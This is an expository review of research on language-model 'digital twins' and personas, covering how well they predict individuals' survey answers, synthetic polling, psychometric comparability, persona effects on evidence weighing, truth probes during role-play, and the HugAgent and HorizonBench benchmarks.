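The table also helps interpret the earlier results. If the 82% ceiling applied to these new questions too, which nobody has tested, relative accuracy would be 77% for random answers, 90% for the empty persona and 91% for the full twin. A relative accuracy in the high 80s therefore may not be evidence that a model's answers reflect anything specific to the individual.

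### High accuracy with low correlation

Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two models try to predict their answers.

| | Answers | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | | | |
| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Model B | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1 |

Model A gives the same middle answer for everyone, so it doesn't capture how people differ, but it is accurate because most people are near the middle. Its correlation is undefined, which Peng and colleagues count as 0. Model B ranks everyone perfectly but is always one point too high.

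Something similar happened in one of the 19 studies, where people rated how much they felt a lack of control. Replacing demographic personas with full ones raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907. Full personas could therefore help a company identify which customers are most likely to welcome a new policy, but they would barely improve its predictions of what a particular customer will say.

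Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that parents should love their children than that people should cheat on their taxes. A model that reproduces this pattern will have a high correlation across questions with almost anybody, even if it gives the same answers for every person. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is the relevant measure for telling people apart.

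The twins' average answer across all participants was also imprecise. It differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

### Is the model or the persona at fault?

Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. The ordinary GPT-4.1 with random sampling turned off did best, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Replacing the raw answers with a summary a tenth as long, mostly test scores and percentiles, worked about as well as the full persona.

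They also trained a conventional machine-learning method, XGBoost, to predict answers from the same personas. Unlike the twins, it could learn from other people's answers to the new question. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. So personality tests and economic games may contain too little information about what someone thinks of, say, hiring algorithms for any model to predict it well.

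XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and from about 75 to match their accuracy, while the twins needed none. This gives the twins a small advantage in roughly predicting who will score higher on a question that nobody has asked yet.

Correlations tended to be higher for questions about reasoning, personality and technology than for political questions and those with a socially desirable answer. This is a problem for simulating persuasion, because many studies of persuasion are about politics.

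### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and describe five:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins differed from each other less than people do. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Asked about their father's education, almost all of them said he had only finished high school.
- Stereotyping: the twins relied heavily on demographics. In a study of surcharges and hidden fees, conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did among both people and twins, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support.
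- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- Ideological bias: the twins were more likely than people to think that others can be trusted, and they were also more comfortable with hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew too much and reasoned too well. For example, they had far more accurate knowledge of fees than their human counterparts.

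Some of the evidence for the first two distortions comes from comparing the distances between answers, as a fraction of the answer scale. A full twin's answers were on average 0.132 from a demographics-only twin's, 0.175 from an empty persona's, and 0.252 from the actual person's. The last figure somewhat overstates the problem, because people's own answers vary when they are asked again. With a human ceiling of 82%, a person's second answer would be about 0.18 from the first. But this inconsistency can't explain why the twins varied so much less than people.

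Some of the distortions may also share a cause. If every twin's answer is too close to the middle of the scale, twins will be most accurate for people whose own answers are near the middle. Insufficient individuation could therefore explain why twins are more accurate for political moderates.

A twin that reproduces a famous finding may be reflecting published research, which was probably in the model's training data, rather than the person. For example, people tend to keep the default option, and a well-known 2003 paper showed this for organ donation. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the human participants showed no default effect for organ donation but did show one for a green energy plan, whereas the twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy. Reminding people to think about accuracy didn't reliably make them less willing to share false headlines, but it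 did have this effect on the twins, as earlier research would predict. Researchers who want to validate twins therefore need experiments that aren't in the training data.

### Synthetic polls

Pollsters usually care about the public as a whole, so they could tolerate errors about individuals if they cancelled out. In an early test, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The overall averages looked very similar, but the match was worse for relationships between variables, such as the link between people's demographics and how warmly they feel towards various groups.

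The Pew Research Center, whose polls supplied the questions for OpinionQA, published its own test in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concludes that synthetic surveys using digital twins estimate the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

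These errors can occur even when the overall result is accurate. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a proposal, and that there are equally many of each. If every Democratic twin supports it and every Republican twin opposes it, the synthetic poll correctly puts total support at 50%, but it shows two unanimous parties when each is in fact divided. Anyone using the poll to plan a campaign to persuade Republicans would wrongly conclude that none of them support the proposal yet.

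Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents, reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had come from chance variation in who was sampled, ten times as many respondents would have cut it by about two thirds. Newer models and live news didn't help either.

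Verasight and Pew found opposite errors in how synthetic respondents represent groups. THESEUS had errors of 10 to 14 points within each party, and Verasight found that it pulled the parties towards an even split. Pew's synthetic respondents made groups look more different than they are. The two tests used different systems and questions, so the direction of the error may depend on how researchers build the twins. That makes the error hard to correct with a general rule, such as always moving the groups closer together.

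Pew Research Center does not currently use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, according to its AI guidelines, *How Pew Research Center is* (Deane, 2026). A Pew page on polling says that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but that the point of a poll is to ask real people. Synthetic respondents could still be useful for testing a questionnaire before a real survey, because a wrong percentage does little harm at that stage.

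### Do the scores mean the same thing?

Psychologists also want to know whether a test measures the same thing in digital twins as in people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the basic comparison on the original Twin-2K-500 data with six other models, some of them newer. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. As in Peng and colleagues' study, correlations across people were low, usually below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions for each person were again much higher.

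The twins were also too rational. Depending on the model, they reproduced 5 to 11 of the 16 biases tested. In a scenario about a vaccine with a small risk of its own, twins built with five of the models refused it 0.2% to 9.4% of the time, while roughly 45% of people refused it. Another task tested whether an arbitrary number would influence estimates of how many African countries there are, but twins built with Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

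Zhang and Ma report another pattern that sounds like strong evidence of bias. The twins' errors had a negative slope when plotted against people's answers, meaning that twins tended to overestimate people who answered low and underestimate those who answered high. But the slope equals

r × (standard deviation of twins / standard deviation of people) − 1

where r is the correlation between twins and people. With r = 0.2 and equal standard deviations it is −0.8, and with random answers it is −1. A negative slope is thus almost unavoidable when the correlation is low, even if the twins vary as much as people do. The smaller standard deviations in Peng and colleagues' data are better evidence that twins are too similar.

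Zhang and Ma then varied the persona and had the twins take Big Five personality tests. Richer personas clearly helped, unlike in Peng and colleagues' accuracy results. This is probably because someone's answers on related psychological scales reveal a lot about their personality, but much less about their view of surcharges. Twins with all the available information did best, and demographics alone gave lower correlations. However, a smaller persona containing only the information most relevant to the Big Five worked nearly as well as the full one, so relevance to the question seems to matter more than length.

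Even with rich personas, the twins' test scores weren't equivalent to people's. Psychologists check for equivalence in stages. Configural invariance means the same items belong together in both groups, so "is talkative" goes with the other extraversion items. Metric invariance also requires each item to be related to its trait equally strongly in both groups. The twins often met the first condition, at least partly, but in Zhang and Ma's main comparison none of them met the second. Over half the items differed, often because the relationship was stronger in the twins. A one-point difference between two twins therefore doesn't necessarily mean the same as a one-point difference between two people.

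Researchers can correct some of this if they collect human answers to the same questions from part of the sample. Removing each item's average error nearly eliminated the differences between the twins' and people's mean trait scores. It had little effect on the correlations for individual items, because subtracting the same number from every twin's answer doesn't change which twins score higher. The correction can therefore make a synthetic average usable, but it doesn't help the twins capture differences between people.

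Telling the twins the date and what was happening at the time also hardly changed accuracy for most models. Zhang and Ma tested this with data from a study that surveyed people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models usually recognised the date, but accuracy for DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, ranged only from 0.765 to 0.770. A researcher who wants to know what someone thought in a particular month can't just put that month in the prompt.

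### Training instead of describing

Milano and Marocco represent each respondent by five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, instead of a description in words. They train a small add-on that turns these numbers into signals for the language model's internal layers. The model itself, either Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters or Llama 3 with 8 billion, stays unchanged. For Qwen, the add-on has 5.9 million parameters, about 0.4% as many as the model.

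The training data are the answers of 15,775 people to a 50-item personality test. Write z for a person's five trait scores, x for an item and y for the answer the person gave. Training adjusts the add-on to minimise

average of −log P(y | x, z)

so it rewards the model for giving a high probability to what people with those scores actually answered. Only 30 of the items went into this training, and Milano and Marocco kept the other 20 for testing.

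To create a synthetic population, they draw sets of trait scores with the same averages and correlations as in the human data. For each item, they pick an answer at random according to the model's probabilities. If they always took the most likely answer, synthetic respondents with the same five scores would answer every item identically, but real people who are equally extraverted can disagree about whether they like parties.

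They test whether the synthetic answers group into traits as human answers do. A factor loading measures how strongly an item is tied to a trait. If hᵢ is the loading of item i in people and sᵢ is its loading in the synthetic population, Tucker's congruence coefficient is

congruence = Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ / √(Σᵢ hᵢ² · Σᵢ sᵢ²)

By convention, a score of 0.85 or more counts as fair similarity. The synthetic population scored about 0.85 on the 20 held-out items, roughly twice as high as when Milano and Marocco described the personality in a prompt. It scored about 0.80 on a different Big Five test.

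This doesn't conflict with Zhang and Ma's finding that twins fail metric invariance, because congruence is a weaker requirement. Congruence would still be a perfect 1 if every loading in the synthetic population were half as large as in people. The population also resembles people partly by design, because its trait scores come from the full 50-item test and the correlations between traits come from the human data. Milano and Marocco acknowledge this, and put more weight on four questionnaires that weren't used to train the add-on, about grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. On each one, the synthetic answers correlated in the right direction with the trait that matters most in published research. But the language model may have been trained on that research, so an unpublished correlation would be a stronger test.

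The method looks most useful for trying out a new personality questionnaire, where researchers need a realistic population rather than copies of particular people. Milano and Marocco don't test whether a synthetic respondent with a real person's scores gives that person's answers. Five trait scores are unlikely to be enough to reproduce a person's opinions, since even digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers correlated only about 0.2 with their human counterparts.

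## Does a persona change how a model weighs evidence?

Even a digital twin that reproduced all of someone's current answers could react to new evidence differently than that person would. Suppose a prompt tells a model to play an opponent of gun control. The model may start from a different stance but treat a study of gun laws as it would without the prompt, or it may also give the study less credit. Only the second is a change in how it weighs evidence. A single answer after the model reads the study isn't enough to tell which happened.

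### Separating the stance from the weighing

Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim, so the quantity to measure is the factor by which each character's odds change. Suppose a model plays a supporter and an opponent of a handgun ban, who think the ban would reduce crime with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both read a study whose results are three times as likely if the ban would reduce crime as if it would not. If the persona affects only the starting probability, both characters' odds triple, so the supporter moves to 0.92 and the opponent to 0.43. If the opponent discounts the study, so that it multiplies her odds by only 1.5, she moves to 0.27.

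In the first case, the opponent moves almost twice as far as the supporter in percentage points, although both weigh the study identically. Researchers should therefore compare the changes in each character's odds instead. They also need a version of the study with the result reversed to distinguish general scepticism (discounting both versions) from motivated reasoning (discounting only the unwelcome one).

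*Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models and found that characters fade over long conversations as the models return to their default behaviour. If a model playing a conservative character becomes more liberal during a long debate, the argument may have persuaded the character, or the model may just be playing the character less faithfully. Comparing the debate with an equally long conversation about something else would help distinguish these explanations.

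### Motivated reasoning

Saloni Dash, Amélie Reymond and colleagues claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-like Motivated Reasoning*, that a persona does change how a model weighs evidence. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, cite the paper as evidence that identities, such as a political affiliation or a gender, bias models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning.

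Pate and colleagues then tested whether models show the same effects without a persona. They repeated four American experiments from 2013 to 2016 on ten models. The original experiments had 8,558 participants in total. In one, people read about an energy law and which parties supported it, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation sided with their party more. In another, people read strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and an immigration bill, and moved towards their party's position if they learned that the parties were polarised.

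The models didn't follow these patterns. Pate and colleagues ranked each experiment's conditions by average answer and compared the models' rankings with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Only 3 of the 22 correlations they could calculate were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53. They couldn't calculate many others because the models often declined to give an opinion. But a model without a persona has no party affiliation, so asking it to justify one may not motivate it at all.

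Two of the experiments also tested whether opinions followed the arguments. Respondents rated the arguments for and against a policy as well as the policy itself. Among people, conditions with better-rated arguments in favour tended to have more support for the policy, with a tau of 0.79 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second. For the models, tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. When GPT-4o mini had to give reasons first, its tau rose from 0.53 to 0.79 and from 0.39 to 0.65, respectively. The human figures aren't a pure measure of good reasoning, though, since people may rate an argument highly because they already like the policy.

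For one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, Pate and colleagues gave models personas that matched the original participants in party, ideology, age and other characteristics. The models' answers changed, but their ranking across conditions was still barely related to people's, with every tau below 0.24. Pate and colleagues take this to suggest that motivational cues don't affect models, even those with personas. The result doesn't establish this, because the averages combine all the personas. If Republican personas discounted a study and Democratic ones gave it extra weight, the average might not move. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Dash and colleagues. To do so, it would have to compare how personas from each party responded to the same information.

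A persona can also affect whose views a model adopts. *From Single to Societal* (2025) studied groups of models with assigned identities and found that they conformed more to others with the same persona. This could be a change in how the models weigh evidence, or just a tendency to go along with their own group without rating its arguments as any stronger.

### The same news for 102 days

*THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave characters with different personas the same evidence over 102 trading days in early 2025. Four models each played an overconfident investor, a loss-averse investor and one who follows the herd. Each day, an investor saw the latest price, news and company filings for Apple or Tesla, plus the result of its previous decision, and chose to buy, hold or sell.

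The personas changed the models' decisions, and the differences between investors were generally larger than those caused by rewording a persona. However, some of the stable differences arose because a character had collapsed into a narrow habit. Imagine that the overconfident investor buys every day and the loss-averse one holds every day. They are perfectly consistent and easy to tell apart, but neither uses the news. To detect this, Wang and colleagues calculated the entropy of each investor's actions:

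entropy = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of days on which the investor took action a. The entropy is 0 for someone who always does the same thing and ln 3, or 1.10, for someone who buys, holds and sells equally often.

Varied actions don't prove that a character is using the evidence, since it could be choosing at random. Some characters did vary their actions, but behaved differently each time the researchers reran the same 102 days. Wang and colleagues include a more direct test of how a character responds to a particular piece of evidence. They check whether the loss-averse investor holds more or less often after a decision that lost money than after one that made money, rather than just how often it holds overall.

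### Do models believe what their characters say?

A model can play someone who believes a falsehood while still representing the falsehood internally as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with truth probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The researchers gave a model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded its activations h at the end of each. They then fitted weights w and a constant c so that

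P(true) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w·h + c))]

was high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The fitted probe can score statements it hasn't seen, and the researchers put many of the scores on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B played 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. Each character had 120 false statements that people of the time would have believed and 120 that they would have rejected. In Sturgeon and colleagues' examples, Darwin would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

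They created the characters in four ways. The two lightest methods were putting biographical questions and answers in the conversation and describing the character in the prompt. A deeper method was fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. The deepest was Open Character Training, which trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.

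To test how firmly a character held a belief, the researchers had it state one of the false claims and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Characters defended the beliefs of their era more often after Open Character Training, the deeper method, than after fine-tuning (62% compared with 14% on Llama, and 42% compared with 17% on Qwen). They rarely defended falsehoods that the character would have rejected (on Llama, 13.5% of the time after Open Character Training and 0.5% after fine-tuning). Open Character Training also made Llama's characters rely on the false claim more often when answering a related question (70% of the time, compared with 35%).

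In one exchange, the fine-tuned Darwin withdraws his claim about the aether, saying he is not a physicist. This is arguably good role-play, because his persona describes him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But a tendency to back down can't explain the whole result, because the fine-tuned characters defended true beliefs of their era 65% of the time and gave way much more readily when a claim contradicted the model's knowledge.

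The probe results are harder to interpret. On Llama, fine-tuning moved the era's false beliefs only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale. All four methods protected these beliefs relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected, but the effect didn't grow steadily with depth. In the original probe's raw units, the gap between the two groups on Llama was 0.46 for biographical facts, 0.86 for a prompt, 0.93 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for Open Character Training.

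When Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on each trained model and used the 0-to-1 scale, the order changed. The gap was 0.20 after Open Character Training and −0.03 after fine-tuning. With the original probe, the gap after Open Character Training was 0.04 on the original scale and 0.39 on a new scale. All three values are positive, so this deeper training probably did change what Llama treats as true, but by an uncertain amount. The probe may also measure how plausible a statement sounds. Its scores are somewhat related to behaviour, since fine-tuned characters defended about 7% of statements with low scores (one standard deviation below average) and 27% of those with high scores.

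The challenge contains no evidence, so the experiment measures how firmly characters hold beliefs rather than how they weigh new information. It still matters for simulating persuasion, because most digital twins rely on prompts. If a prompted character states a mistaken belief without holding it, mild pressure may bring out the model's own view, and the simulated person will give up the mistake more easily than the real one would.

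### Predicting and playing the same character

A model with a coherent idea of how a character makes decisions should be able to predict what it will do when playing that character. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Trust Game, in which the first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The second player receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return.

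Three models first predicted how traits such as age, openness or political views would affect the amount sent, then played 50 characters. The table shows the median rank correlation across nine traits between the predicted and actual order of groups, such as age groups.

| What the model did | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted trust, without hearing about the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
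| Predicted trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Predicted dollar amounts, after reading the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Played with its own trust predictions in the prompt | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These correlations are crude, because many of the traits divide the characters into only a few groups. For citizenship, which has two groups, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Still, the results differ too much for a researcher to assume that a model will play a character the way it describes that character. Reminding the models of their own predictions helped both Llama models but not Gemma. When Mannekote and colleagues supplied altered predictions instead, the models followed them poorly, so researchers may not be able to impose their own theory this way.

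When the models predicted dollar amounts, they also exaggerated the effects of some traits. The predicted and actual shares of the variation in amounts explained by openness differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this respect, the models' descriptions of people were more stereotyped than the characters they played.

In a longer version of the game, the second player always returned $1, $3 or $5, as far as funds allowed, and the models predicted what a character would send up to six rounds ahead. Their errors generally grew with the number of rounds. The repayments are evidence about the other player, so the models may have misjudged how their characters would react to it, although small errors could also have accumulated.

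Showing a trait carries no penalty in this game, but in *MafiaPersona* it can get a player eliminated. Seven models play Mafia, a game in which players try to work out from conversation who is secretly working against them. A persona high in neuroticism made players more nervous in all five model families tested, by 1.8 to 4.1 standard deviations. Some signs of a persona appeared in the models' written reasoning but not in their speech.

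This suggests that a persona can affect more than the style of a model's public answers. But the written reasoning may be part of the performance, and a nervous player doesn't necessarily judge accusations differently. The persona as a whole was hard to recognise. Two independent methods of identifying it agreed 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### Bias or a stereotype of bias?

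A persona prompt usually doesn't specify how the persona evaluates evidence, so the model has to fill this in. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) studied how models fill such gaps. They assigned one kind of characteristic, such as an occupation or political position, and measured others through questionnaires, essays, social media posts and chats.

The models gave the characters traits that nobody had assigned. In Qwen 2.5 32B, sad characters were less conscientious and less open than happy ones, right-wing characters were less agreeable than left-wing ones, and characters in every occupation except economist were extraverted. Where no stereotype applied, the models tended to make characters happy, conscientious, agreeable and open. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) had already found that such assumptions can affect reasoning. On average, models scored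 33% lower on reasoning tests when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one.

Apparent motivated reasoning could arise in the same way. A model may correctly work out what a study shows, then give the answer it associates with a stubborn partisan. This would still help predict people if the stereotype were accurate. But Coppock found that partisans on both sides update roughly in parallel, so a Republican character who dismisses every unwelcome study would poorly simulate most Republicans.

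Researchers could test the stereotype explanation by giving a persona a party label that conflicts with its stated views. For example, they could describe a Republican whose past answers strongly support gun control, then show her evidence on both sides. She will discount the evidence for gun control if the model follows the stereotype, and the evidence against it if the model reasons from her own views. Researchers could also invent a political group, so the model has no stereotype to draw on.

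Probes could help show where the bias enters. Researchers could train a probe to detect which conclusion a table of results supports, then compare its accuracy with and without a persona. If the probe detects the correct conclusion equally well in both cases but the model gives a biased answer with the persona, the bias probably enters after the model has evaluated the evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues' results make this seem likely for prompted personas, but the study tested facts the models had already learned.

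To learn whether the bias resembles that of real people, researchers would also have to give people the same evidence and compare both individual and average reactions.

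## Can a model predict how a person it has read about would change their view?

Comparing a simulated reaction with a real one requires people who have explained their views at length and said how those views would change. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) recruited such people and asked language models to infer what each person thinks now and to predict what that person would think under a hypothetical new condition. The version published in 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, replaced the figures in the 2025 preprint.

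### Two tasks about the same people

The topics were universal healthcare, public surveillance cameras, and zoning rules that allow taller apartment buildings in residential neighbourhoods. Participants rated their support from 1 to 10 and how much reasons such as privacy or fairness mattered to their opinion from 1 to 5. Then they imagined a change, such as rents falling by 10–15% after the city allowed more apartments, and gave new ratings. A chatbot also interviewed them and based its follow-up questions on their answers. More than 120 people took part, but Li and colleagues kept only 54 after excluding people who repeated themselves, wrote very little or mostly challenged the questions.

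The first task has 356 questions about how the person thinks one thing affects another, such as whether more reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras. The researchers took these questions from the interview and hid the answers. The second task has 1,386 questions about the person's new ratings in the imagined situation. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale.

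The participants were predicting their own reactions, and someone who says she would accept taller buildings if rents fell might still object when construction starts. But researchers can ask a hypothetical question twice to estimate a human ceiling on accuracy in predicting changes of view. Two weeks later, 18 participants answered again, and Li and colleagues kept the 13 whose demographic answers were consistent. Under the same scoring rule, they reproduced 84.8% of their answers on the first task and 85.7% on the second. With only 13 people, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 80.9% to 90.4%.

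The best systems scored 77.6% on current views and 68.6% on views under a new condition, which is 7 and 17 points below the human ceiling. These raw scores slightly exaggerate the difference between the two tasks, because random guessing gets 52% on the first and only 43% on the second. The best systems closed 78% of the gap between guessing and the human ceiling on current views, and 60% on views under a new condition. The confidence intervals for models and people overlap on current views, but no model's interval extends above 72.7% on views under a new condition, so the gap there is larger than sampling error can explain.

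Most items in the second task are about reasons, because each imagined situation has one rating of support and several ratings of reasons. Every model did better on support than on reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was correct on 75.1% of the support ratings and 67.4% of the reason ratings.

The tolerance also makes the second task easier than it sounds. If someone's support rises from 5 to 7, a prediction of 5 counts as correct even though it misses the whole change. Predicting that nobody changes their mind would count as correct for every shift of up to two points in support, and the people who discussed policies with a chatbot in DeliberationBench moved by only about one point on average. When Li and colleagues reduced the tolerance to one point on the ten-point scale and required an exact match on the five-point scale, Claude's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 35.0%.

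### Longer interviews and swapped ones

A model that builds up a picture of a person should do better on both tasks when it sees more of the interview. Li and colleagues varied how many questions and answers the model saw, starting from five. With the full interview, accuracy on current views rose by 5.2 points, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy on changed views stayed within one point of its starting value. For three models with separate results (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 32B), it fell by between one and three points.

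Part of this difference may come from the design of the tasks. The later interview questions are often about whether one factor has a positive or negative effect on another, which is also the question in the first task. Each extra answer therefore gives the model more relevant material for the first task, but not necessarily for the second.

Li and colleagues conclude that predicting change depends on a few informative answers. In a test on surveillance with 23 participants, they kept the first seven answers and replaced the rest with talk about the weather, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the first seven answers. In the sample interview they publish, the first question is how far the person supports the policy, and the person says they don't support it at all. Without that answer, a model may have no information about the person's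 starting view. Longer interviews also made one model more confident in its wrong predictions on healthcare and surveillance.

In other tests, the model received an interview with a different person, or with the same person on a different topic. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| What GPT-4o received | Current view, % correct | View under a new condition, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5 | 39.8 |
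| Another person's interview, same topic | 54.5 | 39.3 |
| Same person's interview, another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| Same person's interview, same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| *Random guessing* | 51.9 | 43.1 |
| *The person, two weeks later* | 84.8 | 85.7 |

An interview with a different person was no more useful than demographics, so the gain from the right interview comes from information about the individual. This is more encouraging than the results for digital twins, where hundreds of past answers barely improved accuracy, but HugAgent's interviews are about the policy in question, while the twins had to answer questions on new subjects. When GPT-4o had to use information about a person's views on one topic to predict their views on another, it lost all of the gain on current views and most of the gain on changed ones.

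The gain on changed views may come partly from the survey answers, which the full version includes along with the interview. A model that knows someone's original ratings can get many of the new ones right by repeating the old ones. Li and colleagues could test for this by giving the model only the original ratings and comparing its results with those of the full version.

Li and colleagues interpret the failure across topics as a sign that models match associations within a topic rather than reason consistently as a particular person. Alternatively, someone's views on cameras may reveal little about their views on apartment buildings. Against this, Li and colleagues describe a participant whose fear of crime explains both support for cameras and opposition to cheap housing. Their results for four individuals differ widely. For one, an interview on another topic raised GPT-4o's accuracy on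 changed views from 8% to 55%. For another, accuracy stayed at 30%. Asking human readers to make the same predictions from the same interviews would be a fairer test of the models.

### Whether a view changes, and which way

HugAgent's directional score combines two abilities. Detection is the share of cases in which the model and the person agree about whether the rating changed at all. Direction covers only the cases in which both the person's rating and the predicted rating changed, and is the share in which they moved the same way. Li and colleagues weight the two as

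directional score = 0.3 × detection + 0.7 × direction

On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on detection and 88.9% on direction, for a combined score of 0.3 × 49.4 + 0.7 × 88.9 = 77.0%. Because direction has the larger weight, the combined score is fairly high even though the model did no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a person's view would change. The people who retook the test scored 80% to 90% on detection, depending on the topic.

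The direction of a change in view is often easy to guess without knowing the person. Many of the imagined situations describe a benefit of the policy, such as lower rents, less crime or a household saving of $3,000 a year, so increased support is a sensible guess about almost anyone. GPT-4o had a directional score of 75.6% across the three topics when given only demographics, and adding the person's own answers raised it only to 82.3%. A harder test would use situations that make some people more supportive and others less.

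Li and colleagues conclude from the low detection scores that models tend to keep a person's earlier view. Experiments in which simulated people read arguments have found the opposite error, that they change their views too readily. The detection score can't show which error is more common on HugAgent, because it counts a missed change and a false alarm as equally wrong.

Suppose that 60 of 100 ratings stay the same and 40 change. A timid model predicts 15 changes, of which 5 are real. It is right about those 5 and about 50 of the unchanged ratings, so it scores 55%. An eager model predicts 65 changes, of which 30 are real. It is right about those 30 and about 25 of the unchanged ratings, so it also scores 55%. In general,

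detection = share unchanged + share of correctly predicted changes − share of false alarms

A model that never predicts a change gets a detection score equal to the share of ratings that stayed the same. A model scores below this no-change baseline only if its false alarms outnumber the changes it correctly predicts.

Li and colleagues don't list a no-change baseline under that name, but its detection score may be about 60%. Their simple Global Majority baseline has a directional score of 17.9%, which is about what a forecast of no change for everyone would get if 60% of the ratings stayed the same (0.3 × 60 = 18, plus zero for the direction part). Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B averaged between 57% and 59% on detection across the three topics. If the baseline is 60%, their false alarms slightly outnumbered their correct predictions of change, and making the models more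 willing to predict change would not necessarily help.

Qwen 2.5 32B scored 33% on detection for healthcare. If it scored that low because it rarely predicted a change, about two thirds of the healthcare ratings must have changed. If most ratings stayed the same, the model predicted far too many changes.

This evidence against change aversion is weak because it depends on one figure for a baseline whose other results look odd. Global Majority was within the tolerance 58% of the time, yet its average error was 2.54 points on a five-point scale, and those two figures are hard to reconcile. Counts of misses and false alarms would test for change aversion directly. The comparison should also ignore very small shifts. It currently counts any difference as a change, so an accurate model can appear to have missed one when a person only wavers between 6 and 7.

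### A preference that changes without being restated

An assistant that someone uses for months faces a similar problem, except that nobody tells it which new condition to consider. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than HugAgent, tests whether models notice when something in a user's life has changed what the user wants. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice items about 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month history of conversations with an assistant, averaging about 4,300 messages and 163,000 tokens.

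The researchers start with a hidden record of each user's circumstances and preferences and have language models write conversations from it. The record links preferences that depend on each other, so a change in diet can affect the choice of restaurants. Occasionally, a life event changes two to five preferences at once. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation but doesn't state the new preferences. Later, the user asks for something that depends on one of them, and the tested model has to choose the best of five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

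In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia seeks support after a breakup in September and says she likes answers told as stories. Over the next two months, her restaurant burns down, she wins a heritage award and she announces a run for city council. In the hidden record, her preference switches from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The outdated reply tells a story about her walking to City Hall at dawn, while the intended one tells her to think of herself as the Liberty Bell and gives her a line to say on air.

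The right answer depends on what the generator decided, which can be hard to infer. It isn't obvious, for example, that a candidate for the city council would stop liking stories, or that the intended reply is a step-by-step plan. People found it hard too. On about 900 items, the majority vote of three annotators was correct 56% to 64% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the annotators' disagreements to ambiguity about what the user currently prefers.

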